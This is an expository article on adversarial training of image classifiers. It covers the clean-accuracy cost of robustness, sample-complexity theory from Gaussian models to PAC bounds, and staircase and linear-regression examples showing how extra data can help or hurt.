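# Can more labeled, unlabeled or generated data close the accuracy gap of adversarial training?

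## What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy, and where data comes in

Adversarial training helps image classifiers resist small input changes designed to cause errors. An ordinary classifier can label a photograph of a cat correctly, then call it a truck after an attacker shifts the pixels by amounts no viewer would notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Adversarial training shows the model altered images with their correct labels. It is one of the few defenses that have held up, but the resulting models usually do worse on unaltered photographs. Researchers have disagreed since the late 2010s about how much of that loss comes from a shortage of training images, and so about whether more images would remove it.

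### The attack and the training objective

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image. Without it, the attacker could replace the whole image. Most work on small images measures the change in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and sets ε to 8/255, meaning 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The budget is meant to be small enough that changes within it are label-preserving ("consistent" in some papers), meaning the correct label stays the same.

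Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most for this network and image. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under the worst change.

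Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The attack moves each value by a fixed amount α in that direction, and Π then pulls the result back to within ε of the original image. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within ε of the original and took seven steps of size 2 during training, then twenty steps when testing. Training applies an ordinary gradient update to the network's weights, computed on the attacked images instead of the originals. To check that PGD was finding something close to the worst case, Mądry's team ran it from 100,000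 random starting points around each of a few images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence about attacks that follow gradients, but it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse change that gradients don't lead to.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Some papers call it standard or natural accuracy, and call the share the model misclassifies standard error. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the worst change an attack can find within the budget. A weak attack misses harmful changes, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

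The bound can be very loose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four fixed attacks into a test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual cross-entropy loss, but very confident outputs can shrink the gradient of that loss to zero and stall the attack, so the other raises a loss that ignores the scale of the network's outputs. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

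Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13. The model from Mądry and colleagues, with 87.14% clean accuracy, dropped only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model, with 92.82% clean accuracy, dropped from 66.9% to 26.93%. Anyone relying on the published figures would have thought that most of the loss in clean accuracy had already been eliminated, and with higher robustness than the Mądry model had.

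Clean accuracy is also easy to buy back on purpose, and the TRADES loss shows how. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts: the images a model gets wrong without any attack, and the images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed change tips them over. Their loss has a term for each part:

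$$L(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes the network f when its prediction on an attacked image x′ differs from its prediction on the clean image x. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 for a fairly small network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%, while robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%.

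So a researcher can recover almost ten points of clean accuracy by changing one setting, without any new data. A claim that extra images have restored clean accuracy therefore means little unless robust accuracy held steady or rose at the same time. The second term of the loss doesn't use the label y, so a trainer can compute it on unlabeled images.

### A perfect fit that does not carry over

The puzzle about data is clearest in a table from the workshop paper *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), which compares the training and test accuracies of two CIFAR-10 models.

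| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, training images | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Under attack, training images | not given | 100% |
| Under attack, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training made a model that had almost no resistance to attack withstand it on nearly half the test images, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues had reported the same figures for a widened residual network at ε = 8: 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training, 87.3% with adversarial training, and 45.8% under attack after adversarial training. The loss in clean accuracy depends a good deal on the dataset. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their network's clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, under a perturbation budget roughly ten times as large.

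One possible explanation is that the CIFAR-10 network is too small. Robust classification requires a more complex decision boundary. A straight line may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small squares around them that represent the allowed changes, so the boundary has to bend. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks even predicted the same class for every image, although they could classify accurately after ordinary training.

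The network in the table, by contrast, classifies all 50,000 training images correctly both before and after the attack, so one set of weights can do both on those images. Its errors occur on new images, which makes them a failure of generalization. Ordinary training also fits the training images perfectly, but its clean accuracy drops by 4.8 points on the test set, compared with 12.7 points for adversarial training.

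The inference is limited because a network that fits 50,000 images robustly might still be unable to do so for every image of the same kind. Raghunathan and colleagues wrote only that the table suggests enough capacity. They also left two explanations open. The robust objective may statistically require more samples, or gradient descent may settle on a worse solution than necessary among the many that fit the training set. A shortage of images is the root of the problem only if the first explanation is correct.

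### Two gaps, often confused

The table shows two different gaps. The clean-accuracy gap is the difference between two models' accuracy on the same unaltered test images, which is 95.2% minus 87.3%, or 7.9 points. The robust generalization gap is one model's robust accuracy on the training set minus its robust accuracy on the test set, which is 100% minus 45.8%, or 54.2 points.

The larger gap drew attention earlier. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network that fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Its clean accuracy was still about 87%, so they concluded that generalization fails mainly under attack. Their theorems on sample size concern robust accuracy and do not directly address the clean-accuracy gap.

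The two gaps can change separately, though people confuse them because researchers propose more data as the remedy for both. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) describes how to improve robust test accuracy without new data by keeping an earlier checkpoint instead of training to the end. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm (ordinary Euclidean distance), this cut robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), early stopping was more effective against this overfitting than the other standard techniques compared.

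Better robustness on test images can come with a wider clean-accuracy gap. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) lists results for one architecture, the wide residual network WRN-28-10. TRADES reached 55.4% robust accuracy against 45.8% for plain PGD training, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.0% against 87.3%. A study that adds data but reports only robust accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the clean-accuracy gap narrowed.

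### A fair test of extra data

Suppose a team adds half a million images to the CIFAR-10 training set, trains adversarially, and sees clean accuracy go up. The old 95.2% comes from an ordinary model trained without those images. Ordinary models also improve with more data, so comparing the new result with that figure would understate the accuracy gap.

Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave an ordinary model 500,000 unlabeled images, using a trained model's guesses as labels, and its clean accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.4%. Its robust accuracy was 0.3%, so the extra images did nothing for robustness without adversarial training. The best clean accuracy they got from adversarial training with the same images was 91.8%. The remaining gap is 3.4 points if the ordinary model is trained without the extra images, and 4.6 points if it is trained with them. The size of this increase is uncertain,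 because *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the source of the images, reports a gain of only 0.4 points for ordinary training.

Comparing a robust model with a standard model that has a different architecture or was trained on different images may be good enough for an engineer who wants a robust model as accurate as the one already in use. But it cannot show whether a shortage of data causes the gap in clean accuracy. Testing that requires training both models on the same images with the same architecture, and reporting robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy.

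### Where the extra images come from

Most of the measurements use CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Labeled images are the most direct kind of data to add, but also the hardest to get, because people have to label them. SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a dataset of digits cropped from Google Street View photographs, comes with 531,131 extra labeled images beyond its 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, these extra images are easier than the regular training and test images.

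Unlabeled images are far more plentiful. For CIFAR-10, they usually come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of about 79 million 32-by-32 pictures scraped from the web. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of this collection, but most of the collection shows things outside the ten classes. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* therefore uses a trained model to score the pictures and keeps 50,000 for each class. A model then assigns them labels, known as pseudo-labels, and they are added to the original data for adversarial training. This method is called robust self-training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports gains in robust accuracy from the same collection without curation. CIFAR-10 is an unusually favorable case for this approach because its test images come from the same collection as the unlabeled ones.

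The models that generate extra training images are often trained only on the original training set. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, lists generated samples alongside real ones as a way to enlarge a training set. These models can produce as many images as the available computing power allows, but it is much less clear that the images add information the original 50,000 lacked.

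One view is that the clean-accuracy gap comes from having too few training samples. Small perturbations don't change an image's correct label, and people classify perturbed images easily, so a network trained on enough data should be able to do the same. Another view is that part of the gap would remain even with unlimited data, either because the most accurate classifier and the most robust one are different functions, or because the networks in use cannot represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

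## The case that robust learning needs more samples than ordinary learning

The argument that adversarial training lacks enough data starts from a result in statistics. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in a problem simple enough to work through by hand, a single training example is enough to learn to classify accurately, but learning to classify robustly takes many. The number of training examples needed to reach a given error is called the sample complexity.

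### Two clouds of points

The problem has two classes, labeled +1 and −1, in a space of d dimensions. For images, d would be the number of pixel values. The center of the positive class is an unknown vector θ*, and the center of the negative class is −θ*. Each example has a random label y and equals the matching center plus Gaussian noise:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

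Schmidt and colleagues set the length of θ* to √d, so that a typical coordinate of the center has size 1, and let the noise level σ grow like $d^{1/4}$. When d is very large, the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine weak evidence from many coordinates.

Even so, one labeled example is enough to classify at least 99% of unaltered points correctly, with high probability. The classifier multiplies the example by its label to get a weight vector w = yx, then classifies new points by the sign of their inner product with w. This works because two points from the same class share a center, which contributes ‖θ*‖² = d to their inner product. The largest noise term comes from multiplying two independent noise vectors and has typical size σ²√d. If σ is a small constant c times $d^{1/4}$, that term is about c²d, which is much smaller than d.

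The same classifier does badly under attack. An attacker who can move every coordinate by ε lowers the score of a linear classifier by ε times the sum of its absolute weights, which can be as much as ε√d for a weight vector of length one. A weight vector pointing exactly along θ* has an average score of √d, which stays well above zero under attack when ε is well below 1. But a single example is mostly noise when d is large, and a weight vector pointing along it has an average score of only about √d/σ. An attack with ε much above $d^{-1/4}$ is enough to cancel that score.

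Averaging n label-corrected examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n and raises the average score to about √d·√n/σ, as long as noise still dominates. For this score to exceed ε√d, n must exceed ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples suffices for 99% robust accuracy, for any ε up to 1/4. One example is still enough when ε is below ¼$d^{-1/4}$.

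### Why a better algorithm would not help

No method can do much better than simple averaging. If the number of samples n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, any algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically no better than giving every point the same label.

The proof assumes that each coordinate of θ* comes from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best guess for θ*, written m, is the average of the label-corrected examples, shrunk toward zero by the factor n/(σ² + n). Given the training data, new positive examples follow a Gaussian distribution centered at m, and new negative examples follow one centered at −m with the same spread. If no coordinate of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered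 at zero, so any classifier errs on half the points on average.

With few examples, m is small. Its coordinates have typical size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d), which produces the logarithm in the bound. The attacker needs only one fixed shift per class, and the same shift defeats every algorithm trained on those examples. A classifier with weights along θ* would be robust in this model, but the examples don't contain enough information to find it.

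### What the bound implies for images

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, which is 49 times as many. At a fixed ε, the number of examples that suffices for robustness therefore grows by a factor of √49 = 7, while the lower bound grows by about 4.7 because of the logarithm. The number needed for clean accuracy stays at one. Halving the budget ε cuts the number needed for robustness to a quarter.

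These are growth rates, not counts of images. The main theorems leave their constants unspecified, and the explicit constants in the appendix are very loose. With d = 3,072, σ = $d^{1/4}$/32 and ε = 1/4, by the appendix's bounds, about 222 examples are enough to guarantee robustness. The lower bound for the same setting is less than a ten-thousandth of one example, so it rules out no sample size. Using the theorem to explain why 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are too few is therefore an argument by analogy.

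Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons the bound might not apply to real images. The noise could be much smaller than in the model, or the algorithm could start with some information about θ*, as convolutional networks arguably do through their design. According to later work on self-training in the same model, the extra examples do not all need labels.

### Black-and-white pixels

The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and networks were already fairly robust on them. To see why, Schmidt and colleagues changed the data model so that every coordinate of θ* and x is either +1 or −1. Each coordinate of x matches the class center with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One training example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy.

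Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, at least on the order of ε²d/log d. In this model they can only withstand attacks of about size τ, and beyond 3τ their robust error is at least one sixth, however much data they are trained on. For ε on the order of τ, the bound is √d/log d, which is similar to the Gaussian bound even though the general formula looks worse.

The need for extra samples disappears if every coordinate is rounded to +1 or −1 according to its sign before classification. This nonlinear step works because an attack with ε below 1 cannot change the sign of any coordinate, so rounding restores the original point exactly. A single training example is then enough for 99% robust accuracy. The two data models are about equally easy for ordinary learning, but only one needs many more examples for robust learning.

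The idea also worked on real digits. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust. With no other change to its design or training, it nearly matched the best published robustness at ε = 0.1. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as one would expect, because photographs contain many intermediate shades.

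### Shrinking real datasets

To measure sample complexity on real images, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large, nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. For every subset size and test budget, they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more training images than reaching the same clean accuracy.

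That ordering alone proves little. The attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The SVHN curves are more informative because that dataset is by far the largest of the three. Extra images kept improving robust accuracy there well after clean accuracy had leveled off.

The other two datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a network reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, no method published at the time exceeded 50% accuracy under attack, and the training set was too small to show where robust accuracy would level off with more data. On all three datasets, ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy.

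### The best robust classifier can be a different one

In the Gaussian model, a classifier trained on too few examples is accurate but not robust. Adding examples improves both the clean and robust accuracy of the averaged classifier. The model does not reproduce the loss of clean accuracy seen on CIFAR-10.

This problem doesn't arise in the model partly because one averaged classifier does well enough at both ordinary and robust classification. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) allows any amount of separation between the two Gaussian classes and any correlation between coordinates. In that setting, the best robust classifier generally differs from the most accurate one. The robust classifier moves the class center toward zero as far as the attacker could, then treats the result as the true center. If the noise is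 independent across coordinates and the attack is ℓ∞, it ignores every coordinate whose average signal is ε or less, since the attacker can erase that signal.

Dan and colleagues simulated a case with 50 coordinates, 49 of which had a signal equal to the attacker's budget of 0.1. The averaged classifier kept using those 49, and its robust error stayed above the optimum even with 12,800 examples. A classifier built from the estimated center and covariance, with the attacker's shift removed, approached the optimum. However, it loses the clean accuracy that the 49 coordinates would provide, and more data cannot restore it.

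Their theorems describe how quickly the excess error shrinks, meaning the difference between a trained classifier's error and the lowest achievable one. For ordinary and robust learning alike, it falls in proportion to d/n, but with different factors in front. When the noise has unit variance and the attack has Euclidean length at most ε, their rates imply that robust learning needs more examples by a factor of roughly

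$$\exp\!\big(\varepsilon\|\mu\| - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\big)$$

where ‖μ‖ is the distance from the origin to a class center. With ‖μ‖ = 3, the factor is about 2.4 for ε = 0.3 and about 12 for ε = 1. Depending on how the budget and the separation grow with d, it can stay constant or become exponential in d.

The difficulty of robust learning also depends on how the signal is spread across coordinates. Suppose the class centers lie 6 units from the origin and an ℓ∞ attack has a budget of 6/√d. If the signal is spread evenly over all d coordinates, the attack cancels it completely and no amount of data helps. If the signal is all in one coordinate, the attack has little effect when d is large. Ordinary learning is equally easy in both cases.

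### Classes with room between them

Robust learning needs more samples in these Gaussian examples partly because robust classification is harder even with unlimited data. With ‖μ‖ = 3 and ε = 1, the best possible classifier misclassifies 0.13% of unaltered points, but the lowest possible robust error is 2.3%. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, removed this difference by assuming that some linear classifier gets every point right, even under attack.

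Robust learning still needs more samples than ordinary learning when the classes are only just far enough apart. For any algorithm, there is a distribution of this kind on which its robust error after n examples is at least of order d/n. On the same distributions, ordinary learning that uses the widest-margin boundary between the classes has an error of order 1/n, regardless of d.

A robust classifier must correctly classify the whole region an attacker can reach around each point. If the regions around the two classes almost touch, only one linear boundary fits between them. Finding it requires examples from the very edges of both classes, and the number required grows with the dimension. For clean accuracy, any boundary that separates the classes is enough.

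If the classes are farther apart, leaving space between the two sets of regions, the dependence on d disappears. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this for a simple form of adversarial training that attacks each example in turn and corrects the weights whenever the attacked version crosses the boundary. Its robust error falls in proportion to 1/n, with a constant that depends on the ratio of the data's diameter to the remaining space.

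The theorem requires a linear boundary that separates the classes with a margin, and linear rules on raw pixels do poorly on photographs. So although many real tasks have well-separated classes, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that robust learning on photographs needs few extra samples. The upper bound extends to some curved boundaries through kernel methods, but whether the matching lower bound does too remains open. Xiong and colleagues also caution that most theory about data and robustness rests on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions.

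### Guarantees that hold for every distribution

Another branch of theory, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, makes no assumption about the data distribution. It studies how many examples are needed to guarantee a classifier nearly as accurate as the best one in a fixed class. That number depends on the class's VC dimension, v, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ordinary learning, picking the classifier with the fewest training errors works, and the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to v.

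The robust version of that rule, an idealized form of adversarial training, picks the classifier with the fewest training errors under attack. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this robust rule can fail even when v = 1 and examples are unlimited.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's construction starts with many points, all labeled +1 and too far apart for their attack regions to overlap. Every classifier in the class outputs +1 almost everywhere, but each has "holes", isolated spots near some of the points, where it outputs −1. No two classifiers share a hole. An algorithm can check that a classifier has no holes near the training points, but this gives it no information about the points it hasn't seen. For any sample size, they could build a class in which every algorithm that must pick a single member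 has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

A majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem, because no two classifiers share a hole and so the majority has none. Montasser and colleagues proved that combining classifiers by vote always makes robust learning possible when v is finite, though the number of examples in their guarantee could grow exponentially with v.

Tolerating a few failures can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some hypothesis classes, requiring correct answers on most perturbations instead of all of them lowers the sample complexity to that of ordinary learning, even if the exempt share is tiny. An attacker then has to search for the rare perturbations that still cause errors.

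The exponential guarantee remained the best known for seven years, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) reduced the dependence to linear for cases where some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Its method trains several models adversarially on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor, whether or not such a classifier exists.

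In their proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri consider training a model on every subset of the data and taking a majority vote. If the models trained without a certain example vote incorrectly on an attacked version of it, at least half of them are wrong there. If a perfectly robust classifier exists, every model trained with the example classifies that version correctly. A model's mistakes therefore identify examples it was not trained on. But a class with VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of error patterns, too few to identify many omitted examples. So when each example is left out in turn, the vote fails on at most 60v of them, however large the training set is.

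This is consistent with the Gaussian result because a PAC guarantee has to cover the worst distribution. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, even ordinary learning needs on the order of d examples in that case. In the far easier Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d. Robust learning needs more there because the easy distribution helps ordinary learning much more.

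The 2026 theorems make it harder to conclude that the training set is too small when adversarial training generalizes poorly. A single adversarially trained model can fail where a vote among several models trained on the same data succeeds. But the vote may require many models. Montasser proved that some classes need a number of models exponential in v, no matter how many examples are available, although for linear classifiers the number grows only in proportion to v. The guarantees are also uninformative for a network with tens of millions of weights trained on 50,000 images, because its VC dimension far exceeds the number of images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave it to future work to turn the voting method into a practical form of adversarial training.

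## The case that the clean-accuracy loss comes from too few samples

The sample-complexity theorems concern accuracy under attack, so they don't explain why adversarial training would lower accuracy on unaltered images. Raghunathan and colleagues studied this question in their 2019 workshop paper and again in 2020, and concluded that a small training set can cause the loss by itself. To isolate the effect of sample size, they built a problem in which one predictor is both as accurate as possible and fully robust. The model class contains that predictor, and the training objective is convex, so training reliably finds the objective's minimum.

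Under these conditions, the loss cannot come from a conflict between accuracy and robustness or from a limited model class, since both would remain with infinite data. Raghunathan and colleagues also doubted that a limited model class causes the loss in deep networks, which can fit even randomly labeled images perfectly. Because the training problem is convex, the loss also cannot come from gradient descent finding a needlessly bad solution, a possibility that the CIFAR-10 accuracies alone could not exclude.

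If perturbations preserve the label, one predictor can minimize both clean loss and loss under attack. Let f* be the most accurate predictor on clean data, and suppose its output is the same at x and at every allowed perturbation of x. Its loss under attack then equals its clean loss. Any other predictor's loss under attack is at least its own clean loss, which is at least the clean loss of f*. So f* minimizes both losses, and with infinite data, standard and adversarial training would both arrive at it. Any gap between them in this setting therefore comes from having finite data.

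### A straight line through a staircase

The problem has a single number x as input and a number y as output. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers from 0 to s − 1. With a small probability δ, an input instead falls a distance ε to the left or right of a whole number. The true function rounds x to the nearest whole number and multiplies by a slope m:

$$f^\star(x) = m\cdot\mathrm{round}(x)$$

When m = 1, the graph is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number k, and y is the height of the step plus Gaussian noise. The attacker can move an input only among the points k − ε, k and k + ε on the same step, so the correct output never changes.

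Both training methods fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The pieces join at every possible input, so a spline can match the staircase at all of those inputs. Both methods minimize squared error plus a penalty on bending, measured by the squared second derivative. Ordinary training uses the error at each training point, while adversarial training uses the worst error on that point's tread.

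The straight line y = x passes through the middle of every tread. It errs only at the rare shifted inputs, and only by ε, so its average squared error is δε². Ordinary training finds something close to this line from a handful of examples, because it penalizes bending and a line has none. Adversarial training instead flattens the curve around each training point, because the line is wrong at the edges of every tread. A curve that is flat at both 3 and 4 has to climb steeply between them. Beyond the last tread in the training set, no example raises the curve, so it stays low while the true staircase keeps rising.

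In their simulation, Raghunathan and colleagues made each of the first five treads about twenty times as likely as any later one. With 40 examples, adversarial training produced a staircase that generalized poorly, and ordinary training had the lower error. Adversarial training had the lower error with 25,000 examples, which covered every tread. It flattens a whole tread once the training set includes one point on it, while ordinary training learns the flat shape only from the rare shifted inputs.

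The adversarially trained curve had lower error under attack at every sample size, so with small samples adversarial training does trade clean accuracy for robustness. A milder procedure, which adds random points from each tread instead of the worst ones, caused a similar loss with small training sets, so the loss doesn't require a search for the worst case.

The damage can also be arbitrarily large. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues analyzed a version in which each tread is a continuous interval, inputs rarely come from the upper half of the staircase, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of treads s. The least-bending curve that fits whole treads leaves the last sampled tread exactly level and never rises again. Its error exceeds that of ordinary training by a factor that grows at least as fast as s². This factor grows without limit even though the number of examples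 does too, because the function gets more complex at the same pace. Whether a training set is too small therefore depends on the complexity of the function being learned.

### When adversarial training helps

With m = 0, the staircase is a flat line and the robust predictor is as simple as possible. Adversarial training then has lower clean error than ordinary training. Ordinary training with few examples tends to tilt the line to fit the noise, and adversarial training suppresses this tilt by requiring equal outputs across each tread. Without noise, both methods would find the flat line from one example. The benefit is small. Raghunathan and colleagues plotted it on an axis that reaches 0.0015 in mean squared error, while the axis for the staircase with m = 1 reaches 0.025.

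Raghunathan and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. They trained a small three-layer network on subsets ranging from 120 digits to all 60,000, with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Adversarial training gave lower clean error than standard training, by the widest margin on the smallest subsets, and the two methods converged to the same small error as the data grew. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had reported a loss of clean accuracy on MNIST. Raghunathan and colleagues traced that result to adversarial training that had not converged, and saw no loss after they changed how the network's weights were initialized. This is a caution for the staircase argument too, because a loss caused by failed optimization can look just like one caused by too few samples.

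Robust training can also raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 if the attacker rotates and shifts images instead of altering pixel values. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, while robust accuracy against a grid of rotations and shifts rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Whether robust training lowers clean accuracy therefore depends on the kind of perturbation, even with the same images and architecture.

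### One extra point in three dimensions

The 2020 paper moves from splines to noiseless linear regression to find out exactly when correctly labeled extra points do harm. Each input vector x has the output y = xᵀθ*, where θ* is an unknown parameter vector. The training set has fewer examples than dimensions, so many parameter vectors fit it perfectly. The minimum-norm estimator is the shortest of them. Large networks can also fit their training data perfectly in many ways, so the solution that training reaches depends on something besides the training loss. Researchers call a built-in preference for some solutions over others an inductive bias.

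The standard estimator fits only the original examples. The augmented estimator also fits extra points, which stand in for perturbed inputs and carry their correct outputs. The standard error of an estimate θ, meaning its average squared error on unaltered inputs, is

$$L_{\mathrm{std}}(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^\star)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^\star), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

The matrix Σ, the covariance of the inputs, makes a mistake in some direction more expensive the more the inputs vary along it.

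In this example, θ* = (1, 0, 1), Σ = diag(1, 5, 1), and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), whose output is 1. The extra point, (1, 1, 0), also has output 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, so it counts as a label-preserving perturbation of the training point, though not a small one.

The training point fixes the third coordinate of the standard estimator at 1 and leaves the other two free. The shortest solution sets them to zero:

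$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}} = (0,0,1), \qquad \hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}}-\theta^\star = (-1,0,0), \qquad L_{\mathrm{std}} = 1\cdot 1 = 1$$

The augmented estimator must also satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The shortest way to do that is to split the 1 equally:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{aug}} = \big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1\big), \qquad \hat\theta_{\mathrm{aug}}-\theta^\star = \big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{std}} = 1\cdot\tfrac14 + 5\cdot\tfrac14 = 1.5$$

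Adding a correct example raised the error from 1 to 1.5, even though it moved the estimate closer to the true θ*, reducing the squared distance from 1 to ½. The extra example halved the mistake in the first coordinate but introduced one in the second, where the standard estimator had been right and a mistake of the same size adds five times as much to the error.

The outcome depends on both θ* and Σ. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the first two diagonal entries of Σ. The augmented estimator sets both open coordinates to the average of θ₁* and θ₂*, so it misses each by half their difference. The standard estimator misses each coordinate entirely. The extra point therefore raises the error exactly when

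$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{4}\,\big(\theta_1^\star-\theta_2^\star\big)^2 \;>\; \lambda_1\big(\theta_1^\star\big)^2+\lambda_2\big(\theta_2^\star\big)^2$$

For θ* = (1, 0, 1) the condition reduces to λ₂ > 3λ₁, and 5 is greater than 3.

### The benefit and the cost of an extra point

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper covers any number of original and extra points. The original data reveal nothing about part of θ*, namely its projection onto the directions that no training point touches. Call v the piece of that missing part that the extra points reveal, and w the piece that stays hidden. The two pieces are perpendicular. The standard estimator misses v + w and the augmented one misses only w, so subtracting their errors gives

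$$L_{\mathrm{std}}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{std}}) - L_{\mathrm{std}}(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{aug}}) = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

The first term, the benefit of learning v, is never negative. The second term can have either sign. If it is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, the extra data are harmful.

In the example, the missing part of θ* is (1, 0, 0). Its projection onto the direction of the extra point is v = (½, ½, 0), which leaves w = (½, −½, 0). The benefit is ¼ + 5/4 = 1.5, and the cross term is 2(¼ − 5/4) = −2. The total is −0.5, which matches the increase in error from 1 to 1.5. The cross term is negative because of the second coordinate, where v is +½ and w is −½. These canceled while the estimator was missing both, but once the extra point supplied v, the error from w remained.

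Corollary 1 gives three conditions under which extra points cannot increase the error. One is that Σ is the identity matrix, because wᵀΣv is then wᵀv, which is zero. With this Σ, the error in the example would have fallen from 1 to ½, and the estimator's bias toward short vectors would have matched how test error weights mistakes. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore attribute the increase in error to a "wrong" inductive bias.

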